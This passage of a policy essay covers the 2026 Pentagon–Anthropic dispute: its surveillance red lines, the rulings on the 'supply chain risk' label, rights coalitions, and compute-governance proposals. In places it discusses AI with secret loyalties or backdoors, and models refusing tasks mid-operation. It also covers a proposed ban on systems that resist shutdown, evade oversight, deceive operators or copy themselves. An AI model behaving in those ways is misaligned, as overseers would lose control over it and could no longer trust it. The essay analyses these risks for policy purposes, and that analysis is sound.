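| Trace everyone at a protest in Paris | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Not covered | Not covered |

If OpenAI's amended terms are as strong as the company suggests, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. If they are weaker, Americans lost some protection when the Pentagon changed suppliers. Either way, because there were several suppliers, the Pentagon had an alternative when Anthropic refused.

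### How much surveillance is lawful

The Pentagon could truthfully say that it was not asking Anthropic to break the law. The ACLU and CDT call this "cold comfort" in the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), because so much surveillance of Americans is lawful or has never come before a court.

Their main example is the data-broker loophole. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has acknowledged buying location data from phones in the United States. It keeps the data in a separate database that its staff can search with only internal approval. Special Operations Command bought access to a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one elsewhere. Other military customers bought data from a broker whose code was in a Muslim prayer app and dating apps.

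The data for sale includes internet traffic records as well as locations. The NSA, Cyber Command and three other parts of the Pentagon have bought these records, which can reveal which websites people visit. The government could never have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, according to a 2022 report for the director of national intelligence that the ACLU and CDT also quote. Phones had the same effect, and the government could then buy the data they produced.

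Suppose a military analyst suspects that foreign agents are behind a protest in Chicago. The analyst could buy a month of location data, pick out the 5,000 phones that were at the protest and find where each one is kept overnight. Given web records for the same phones, a language model could write a paragraph on each owner's job, religion, health and politics. No step clearly requires a warrant, and the law does little to limit how many of the 5,000 people the agency may profile.

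Legal interpretation creates another gap besides data purchases. ACLU and CDT argue that intelligence agencies read the Constitution narrowly when information is public or someone has shared it with a company, and that they look for loopholes in the statutes. One of their examples is the bulk phone-records programme, which officials considered lawful for years until an appeals court disagreed. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore lets the customer's lawyers decide what is permitted, at least until a court hears a case.

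Such cases are rare because people seldom learn that an agency has watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), ACLU lawyers challenged Section 702 on behalf of journalists and campaigners, but the Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their messages.

The law has improved a little since the brief, because the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* that June, but no court seems to have applied the ruling to purchases of data. The argument that "lawful" settles very little is therefore still sound for now. Anthropic made much the same argument in its statement, using the purchase of Americans' movement and browsing records as its example. The ACLU and CDT brief cites the essay by Amodei, an AI executive worried about totalitarianism who had identified the same gap in the law as the digital-rights lawyers.

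### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the "supply chain risk" label under Section 3252, a law that covers sensitive military computer systems. Lin suspended all three on 26 March. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). The government appealed.

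Lin went further in her final ruling on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused Section 3252. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic lost only a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

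The finding of retaliation relied on the government's own words. In his four-page memo, the only written justification, Michael said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of hidden backdoors. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining reason.

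Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael was still negotiating after the government applied the label, and officials were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in April.

Michael's worry about backdoors, or what Forethought calls secret loyalties, deserves to be taken seriously in general. But the remedy is an independent audit of the model, and the government did not explain in its evidence why the tests it already ran on each version of Claude were inadequate.

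### The ruling in Washington

The second label was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. In April a panel of the court refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed one company's financial loss against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

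On 25 September the panel upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas had also sided with the government in the dispute over SAVE. The 2018 law is broader than Section 3252. It covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

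The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate", which the majority took to be skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, so on this reading it manipulates Claude, and a model that refuses a task denies the Pentagon use of the product.

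Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model the military is already running. The majority accepted that this might be true of an existing version but noted that the Pentagon will need new ones. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile acts by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

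Henderson has the stronger argument. Every AI developer shapes what its models will do, so the majority's definition could cover all of them, and the Pentagon could choose which to label. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to pressure contractors. The majority's strongest point is that the 2018 law, unlike Section 3252, does not mention an adversary.

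### How far the courts disagree

Both rulings can be right about the meaning of "supply chain risk" because they interpret different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252.

The two rulings conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas, since Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted that term. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin, and so does the breadth of the first ban. A customer who only wanted different terms could have changed supplier without stopping thousands of other companies from doing business with Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the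 narrower label.

The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to hear from Anthropic before acting. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping this. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, and added that Anthropic suffered no harm because it had a hearing later and lost. The claim of urgency is weak because the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

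On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government.

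Forethought hopes that AI companies will write limits into their government contracts, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that does this and refuses to back down may lose its military business. A company might still be able to train a model to refuse illegal orders without that risk, since the Pentagon says it wants only lawful uses. But the company and the Pentagon may disagree about what is legal, and the case gives the Pentagon a way to win that disagreement without going to court first.

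Lin's ruling only partly protects such companies, because it left open whether a company's decision about how customers may use its technology is itself protected speech. A company that refuses without publicly criticising the government might therefore have a weaker constitutional claim than Anthropic did.

### The case against a private veto

The government's only outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit was Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump. Thayer, who wrote the supporting brief, argues in an AFPI statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei, unlike government officials, does not answer to voters.

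This argument should make catastrophic-risk groups uncomfortable, because they too fear AI executives with power over the armed forces. A chief executive who could deny soldiers a tool in the middle of a battle in some ways resembles one who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system. The important difference is that Anthropic declared its limits in advance, in a contract that the Pentagon had accepted and could choose not to renew. Michael, however, alleged that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, Anthropic said at a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to either prohibition.

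The argument is also much stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance, because a commander may need to know that a weapon will fire, but tracking people in Chicago is not a battlefield decision. Elected officials are accountable for such surveillance only if voters and courts find out about it, and the gaps in the law make that unlikely.

### Three positions among rights groups

Several digital-rights groups backed Anthropic in court. The ACLU and CDT focused on surveillance and told the judges why the company's warnings mattered to the public. EFF joined a brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That brief was about the First Amendment, so its signatories did not need to agree on surveillance or AI. Members of the coalition against Section 702 likewise do not need to agree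 on other issues.

The company had many other allies. The docket lists briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. No organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk appears to have filed one in the D.C. Circuit, although Anthropic's position came partly from their concerns. (Joint letters to Congress followed, and are part of the next section.)

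Access Now and others filed a brief in support of neither party. Such a brief lets an organisation tell judges what is at stake without endorsing either side's case. This makes sense for groups that work internationally, since they can oppose the Pentagon's demand without presenting a company that supplies AI to the military and intelligence agencies as a defender of human rights.

EFF supports Anthropic in court but is sceptical about relying on the company. In February it urged Anthropic not to give in, and later called it "entirely reasonable" for a company to insist on its own guardrails while the law has such gaps. When Lin ruled in August, EFF welcomed the decision in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) but complained that Congress had left people's privacy to "the whims of private companies". It also noted that Anthropic was not beyond reproach and might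 itself permit some surveillance affecting Americans.

EFF is right about this, and the events of 2026 are the best evidence for it. Anthropic kept its promise, and it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Americans' protection then depended on the wording that OpenAI negotiated, and a future supplier might negotiate nothing. The terms were also secret until the dispute made them news, so the people they were supposed to protect had no say in them.

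Even so, Anthropic's refusal, unlike a quiet contract, brought the purchase of Americans' data before judges and legislators and showed other companies' staff that refusing was possible.

### A red line that protects only Americans

In its statement, Anthropic supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and objects only to domestic mass surveillance. When someone posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people concerned about catastrophic risk, one reader asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. The reader, who is not American, argued that liberal democracies should oppose all mass surveillance. Another reader agreed about surveillance but thought the company's critics often ignored the hard trade-offs it faced.

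The criticism is fair. Using AI to turn scattered records into a profile of someone's life harms a student in Nairobi as much as one in Ohio. Foreigners abroad also have less legal protection from American agencies than Americans do, so by Anthropic's own argument about gaps in the law, they have a greater need for a contractual limit.

An intelligence agency exists to spy on foreigners and would never have signed a contract that stopped it from spying on particular targets such as foreign officials. Anthropic could give this as a reason for limiting its red line to domestic surveillance, but it does not explain why the company could not also have objected to profiling whole populations abroad. A wider red line would have been harder to defend in Washington, and the Pentagon rejected even the narrow one.

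Who would be protected inside the United States is also unclear. Anthropic's public statement refers to "domestic" surveillance, which would cover anyone living in the country, but the court documents describe a ban on mass surveillance of "Americans". OpenAI's phrase, "US persons", normally means citizens and permanent residents in surveillance law, so it would leave out foreign students and immigrants without legal status, whom the government has more interest in tracking than it does most citizens.

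Limiting only domestic surveillance leaves out different things that digital-rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups care about. A president planning to take power in the United States would need to watch Americans, so a domestic limit covers the surveillance that matters most in that scenario. But it does nothing for Access Now's partners abroad, and it would not stop the United States from helping a friendly government watch its own opponents.

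### Putting the limit into law

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions correspond to Anthropic's red lines. Unlike a contract with one supplier, the Act would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

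A law of this kind would make mass surveillance of Americans illegal, so the Pentagon's own policy of contracting for "any lawful use" would exclude it. No company would have to risk a blacklisting to keep it out. The law would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected legislators would have set the limit.

A law restricting the Pentagon would not cover the FBI or ICE, which also buy Americans' data. The Pentagon's lawyers would still be the first to decide what counts as mass surveillance, and people would still have trouble finding out that an agency had watched them. To be effective, the law would need a precise definition of mass surveillance, records that an outside body could inspect, and a way for people to sue.

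The annual defence bill is the most promising route for a limit on AI-enabled domestic surveillance, but supporters of Section 702 want to use the same bill to renew that law. Rights groups that want the limit would therefore be asking Congress to add it to a must-pass bill while keeping the Section 702 renewal out.

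## Joint letters, declarations and bills of 2026

In March 2026, three catastrophic-risk groups joined digital-rights groups in asking Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without court approval. Another letter, a declaration and a proposed amendment to the defence bill also combined the concerns of both kinds of group that year. However, catastrophic-risk groups seem to have stayed out of Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit.

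### The letter of 133 organisations

Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, sent the letter to congressional leaders on 19 March 2026. Section 702 was due to expire in April, and the House was expected to vote on renewing it the following week. The 133 signatories asked Congress not to renew the law until it had closed the data-broker loophole.

Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) drew much of its argument from the Anthropic dispute. The signatories warned that the Pentagon was "a mere contract dispute away" from using AI to make purchased data far more invasive. They used the word "catastrophic" about the right to privacy and did not mention coups or loss of control over AI.

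The three catastrophic-risk signatories were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The digital-rights signatories included the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and Access Now. Most of the others were civil-rights, labour, consumer and local groups, from the teachers' union AFT to Nuclear Watch South. The conveners evidently thought AI groups' names would help. The opening paragraph of their press release, Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose*, names only eight signatories, including FLI.

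EFF did not sign. It considers Section 702 unconstitutional and may not have wanted to imply that Congress could renew the law after closing a single loophole, but that is a guess. Among catastrophic-risk groups, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, did not sign either. Buying phone location data has little to do with the dangers these groups usually talk about.

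The letter was also narrower than the anti-surveillance coalition's usual programme, because it left out a warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data. By signing it, FLI and Encode backed only one of the coalition's two main demands.

The letter has had little visible effect. A week before it, legislators from both parties had introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would close the loophole (Office of Congressman Warren Davidson's *Davidson Introduces Sweeping FISA Reform Bill* (2026)). On 14 April, 53 members of Congress asked their leaders for both the data-broker reform and a warrant requirement, the Asian Pacific American caucus announced (CAPAC 2026). The earlier letter may have encouraged some of them, but reformers had been making both demands for years.

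That month the House nevertheless passed a three-year renewal without either reform. In a June letter that EPIC (2026) published, campaigners complained that the bill's supposed warrant requirement only restated existing law. The bill never became law, and agencies can still buy the data.

### The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington policy group that works on both the safety of advanced AI and its present harms, so it only partly counts as a catastrophic-risk group. In June it announced a second letter, with separate versions for the House and the Senate. The House version, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), is dated 18 June, six days after Section 702 lapsed, and has 14 signatories. *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, ARI's announcement by Rocco,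 also gives the number as 14 but lists 15 names. The extra name is the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which may have joined late or signed only the Senate version.

EPIC, CDT, Demand Progress and the Brennan Center signed, but the ACLU, Access Now and EFF did not. Nor did FLI, Encode or The Alliance for Secure AI.

This letter included both of the coalition's main demands, and its argument about AI was more specific than the one in March. The signatories cited research by Simon Lermen and colleagues on using language models to identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. An official could use that technique to look for whoever wrote an anonymous essay, without access to any government database.

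ARI's letter is unusual because a group concerned with advanced AI seems to have led a campaign on surveillance rather than joined one. Congress had not acted on either demand by early December, but civil-rights groups have taken up the AI argument. In August a coalition that included EPIC (2026) repeated both demands and warned that AI surveillance could disproportionately harm Black, Brown and immigrant communities.

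### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI organised the third joint position, which is mostly about other topics. From 26 to 28 January 2026, FLI brought political, religious, labour and community leaders together in New Orleans. About 90 people attended, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website summarising a report in The Verge. Hardin (2026), writing for FLI in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, explains that participants had written the text over several workshops and ratified it at the meeting. FLI published the text on 4 March.

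Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a preamble by FLI and 33 principles, and signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Six of them come under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power". These are mainly about companies, for example opposing AI monopolies and government bailouts. Two matter more for a power grab:

- Decisions about AI's role in transforming society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree".
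- AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is close to what catastrophic-risk groups mean by entrenchment.

Under the principles on liberty, AI must not curtail freedom of speech, religious practice or association. It must also be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", which would rule out AI with secret loyalties. People should be able to correct and delete their data, including inferences drawn from it. If this rule applied to governments, someone whom a model had wrongly labelled as a member of a mosque could have the label removed.

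None of the 33 principles mentions surveillance, warrants, the police or intelligence agencies. A government that scans faces at protests could endorse the principle on liberty and claim that its cameras do not curtail anyone's freedom. The principle on superintelligence is much harder to evade because it would prohibit development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

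The online version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists FLI, Encode, The Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI and PauseAI among its signatories. The signatories closest to digital-rights groups are the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law and the Demand Progress Education Fund, the sister organisation of Demand Progress. Common Cause, Public Citizen and Protect Democracy, which work on democracy and government accountability, also signed. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, signed as an individual.

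The ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT, Access Now and Fight for the Future are not on the list. Some of the principles might have put them off. Compulsory labels on AI-generated content raise free-speech questions in American law, and a ban on superintelligence would need an authority with power over developers (discussed in the next section). The presence of right-wing figures such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck is a less likely reason, because digital-rights groups have worked with the right against bulk surveillance since 2013.

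FLI is also spending up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states about AI's effects on ordinary Americans, especially on children and jobs. The poll results that FLI displays beside the declaration cover human control, child safety, companies' legal responsibility and superintelligence, but not state surveillance.

### Foushee's amendment to the defence bill

Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, came closer to giving the two groups' concerns equal weight. In February she criticised both the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic over surveillance and the company's reported weakening of its safety commitments (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026)). In June she proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have stopped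 the Pentagon from spending money on certain kinds of AI.

The official summary in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) describes a ban on AI for domestic surveillance "or other activities that may violate privacy, civil rights, or civil liberties". Foushee's revised text of 23 June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is narrower and forbids AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act or the Pentagon's privacy directive.

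The revised version covers surveillance of anyone in the United States, including foreign students, and of citizens and permanent residents abroad. Read literally, it would forbid using AI for such searches even with a warrant. But agencies maintain that they do not need a warrant for data they buy, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that analysing a month of purchased phone locations from a protest in Chicago was still allowed. The text also exempts lawful foreign intelligence, so agencies could probably still use AI on Section 702 data. It therefore leaves open the loophole that all 133 signatories had asked Congress to close.

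The provisions on loss of control are much broader. They apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-3 had already passed in 2020. The Pentagon could not use such a system if the defence secretary found that it posed an unacceptable risk to human control. A separate ban covers systems that show they can do any of the following without human authorisation:

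- substantially improve their own capabilities
- resist being shut down, evade oversight or deceive the people in charge of them, whether or not they succeed
- copy themselves or acquire significant computing power or money
- break into critical infrastructure.

The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably do these things after modification. That might include many current models, since a model that can write a persuasive lie could presumably deceive its operator. The amendment would therefore have severely restricted the Pentagon's use of advanced AI while adding fairly little to existing limits on surveillance.

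It would also have given the defence secretary the main decision about loss of control, only months after Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It would have guaranteed the developer notice of a proposed finding and a chance to respond, a safeguard that would have helped Anthropic. The Pentagon would also have had to review the risks of surveillance and loss of control, and publish an unclassified summary.

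The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to mass casualties, the destruction of infrastructure, an irreversible loss of control over AI or the compromise of national-security systems. A president's use of obedient AI to cancel an election would not clearly meet this definition. The amendment combines limits on surveillance with a test for catastrophic risk but omits the AI-enabled power grab, the danger that most obviously connects the two.

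The House never voted on Foushee's amendment. Members could offer only the amendments that the House Rules Committee had approved for the debate. The committee approved more than 300 (E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*), but House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments up for debate, does not include Foushee's. She had submitted it after the deadline and without a Republican co-sponsor. Lateness alone does not explain the exclusion, because the first five amendments on the committee's list, all from the Republican Chip Roy, were also late.

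A Republican proposal seems to have failed in the same way. Lauren Boebert submitted a ban on the Pentagon buying American citizens' data, but it does not appear among her amendments on the list either. The House did approve a pilot programme to stop phone apps from leaking data that could expose service members to commercial tracking, but it did not get to vote on whether the Pentagon should buy Americans' data.

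No organisation from either group appears to have publicly endorsed Foushee's amendment, so it was not fully a joint position. Democrats will control the next House and could bring it back.

### Solidarity Over Surveillance

Other coalitions have formed without any catastrophic-risk groups. Free Press, a media-reform organisation, and the Disinfo Defense League launched Solidarity Over Surveillance on 28 May with 23 other groups, including the NAACP, Fight for the Future, Muslim Advocates and the Library Freedom Project. FLI and Encode are not on the launch list, but this does not show that anyone excluded them, because the ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT and Access Now are not on it either.

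The coalition's partners plan to run webinars and training sessions around the country, and teach people to use open-records requests to find out which surveillance companies their local governments work with. According to Free Press' *Dozens of Civil-Rights and Civil-Liberties Groups Launch 'Solidarity Over Surveillance'* (2026), they also want to stop brokers from selling data to law enforcement, resist new data centres and challenge the government's use of domestic-terrorism powers.

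Some of the organisers' language would suit a catastrophic-risk group. Jaime Longoria of the Disinfo Defense League said that surveillance systems must be challenged "regardless of who wields them", which is also the main reason to limit them before anyone attempts a power grab. But the coalition also promises to call out leaders whose "racist and xenophobic ideals" have fuelled surveillance, which would be awkward for FLI while it is recruiting conservatives such as Bannon. The March letter avoided this problem by making only one demand. At least eight members of Solidarity Over Surveillance, including Common Cause and UnidosUS, had signed it alongside FLI.

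### How deep the cooperation goes

The table shows which of the main organisations signed the three joint texts.

| Organisation | March letter on Section 702 | June letter on Section 702 | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encode | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARI | No | Yes | One staff member |
| MIRI | No | No | One staff member |
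| Demand Progress | Yes | Yes | Sister organisation |
| EPIC | Yes | Yes | No |
| CDT | Yes | Yes | No |
| ACLU | Yes | No | No |
| Access Now | Yes | No | No |
| EFF | No | No | No |

Nine of the 14 organisations on the June letter had also signed in March, but none of the nine works mainly on AI safety. An April letter on Section 702 (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) apparently had no catastrophic-risk signatories. The digital-rights groups campaigned all year, and each catastrophic-risk group seems to have joined them briefly.

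Shared drafting has been limited too. Participants in FLI's workshops drafted the declaration together, but the largest digital-rights organisations did not sign it. ARI and its partners probably negotiated the wording of the June letter, since agreeing on two demands and a set of research citations takes more work than collecting signatures. In March the conveners took an argument that digital-rights groups had used for years, updated it to include the Pentagon dispute, and invited AI groups to support it.

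Demand Progress is the strongest link between the two sides. It convened the March letter and signed the June one, and its sister organisation endorsed FLI's declaration. Colin McGlynn, one of the Education Fund's AI policy advisers, also signed the declaration personally. FLI and Demand Progress have each supported a project the other cares about, although there is no evidence that they agreed to exchange support.

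There is no public sign that catastrophic-risk groups paid for any of the work on Section 702. They could afford to make a difference, since five percent of the maximum budget for FLI's advertising campaign would be $400,000, or about 13 percent of EPIC's 2024 revenue.

A sceptic could say that all this matters very little, because signing a letter takes almost no effort. An organisation can approve one in an afternoon, and nobody checks whether its staff ever raised the subject with a legislator. Without FLI, Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI, the March letter would have had 130 signatories and the same demand. It seems very unlikely that any vote in Congress depended on those three signatures.

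That criticism is largely right about the March letter's effect on Congress, but signing can carry some political risk. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "AI doomerism". A digital-rights group that lobbies Republicans therefore takes a small risk by appearing beside FLI. FLI probably risked less by signing the March letter, since many of the conservatives it wants to recruit also dislike warrantless surveillance.

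By signing the letter, FLI and Encode also went on record with Congress that agencies should not buy data they would otherwise need a court's approval to collect, and then feed it into AI. If either group later supported a safety measure that let the government collect data on AI users without a court's approval, Access Now and the ACLU could object that it was contradicting the letter they had all signed.

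## Safety proposals that centralize power

Some proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would give governments more information and power, which is in tension with the March letter that FLI and Encode signed against government data purchases. Proposals that give a government, an international body or a few firms new authority over AI could make digital-rights groups doubt their new allies.

Safety proposals that centralize power vary widely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future inventions might require surveillance of everybody. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Other writers want a single state-backed project to develop the most advanced AI.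 The newest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would put outside testers and evaluators into the leading AI companies.

| Proposal | Subjects | Watchers | What the watchers can stop | What limits the watchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's surveillance system | Everyone | Software, then human officers | Any act that looks like preparing mass destruction | Several parties must agree to its use |
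| MIRI draft treaty | Chip owners, AI companies and researchers | The US, China and an international technical body | Large training runs and some research | A veto for each of the two governments |
| Single state-backed project | Its own staff and would-be rivals | The government that runs it | All other advanced AI development | Whatever oversight a secret programme allows |
| Amodei's plan | A few AI companies | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside the companies | Training, internal use or release of a risky model | A defined administrative process |

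### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Out of billions of people, a few would use one, and police who investigated afterwards would be too late. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually gain a capability that makes devastation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and at acting together.

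To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom describes a society where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. The system blurs intimate images and can hide people's identities until investigators need them.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build such a system now. He warns that even a standby version would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it could operate. But he gives no clear test for when the danger has become great enough, so a government could claim at any time that it had. A leader could also use the system to entrench their power, which gives catastrophic-risk groups their own reason to reject it. None of the groups that signed the joint letters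 appears to have proposed anything like it.

### Watching things instead of people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) has a similar fear. In *Surveil things, not people*, he worries that one person's share of the world's resources might become enough to destroy the world. He proposes monitoring dangerous equipment, which he calls heavy technology. People could still own it but could not use it unobserved, and the authorities would leave everything else alone.

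In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel warned against both unaccountable surveillance and surveillance too limited to prevent a disaster. He hoped that AI and cryptography could ease this tradeoff by letting an authority learn only what it needs to know. An airport sniffer dog already does this by signaling whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything about the owner's medicines or letters.

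Chips for training AI are good candidates for this approach because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. A public register of data centres would not record anyone's messages, location or face, so digital-rights groups would have little reason to oppose one.

### Compute limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more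 than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft also covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but have 120 days to move them to declared facilities, where their use would be monitored through inspections, cameras and power measurements. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so someone with a smaller cluster could not easily cheat.

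An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. The head of that body could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. As a last resort against a country building superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

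These rules closely resemble Christiano's and mostly regulate things rather than people, but they could still expose people's data. To check that a data centre was only running existing models, inspectors might rerun some of its computations, which could include customers' chatbot conversations. The draft acknowledges that the chips may hold sensitive user data and calls for narrow, secure methods, but it leaves the details for later.

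A bigger problem is that the draft already looks out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was unclear whether existing models could speed up AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people use them, which "would require more invasive measures". By November 2026 Amodei wanted a legal limit on using new models to improve their successors. An agreement negotiated now would therefore probably require monitoring what people ask AI systems to do, as well as where the chips are.

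### Researchers and undeclared chips

The draft's research restrictions apply directly to people. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years a single chip could do work that now takes 16, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They consider that morally undesirable and possibly infeasible, so they want to stop the research that would make it necessary, which in effect means watching some researchers closely.

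An international body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in selected organisations.

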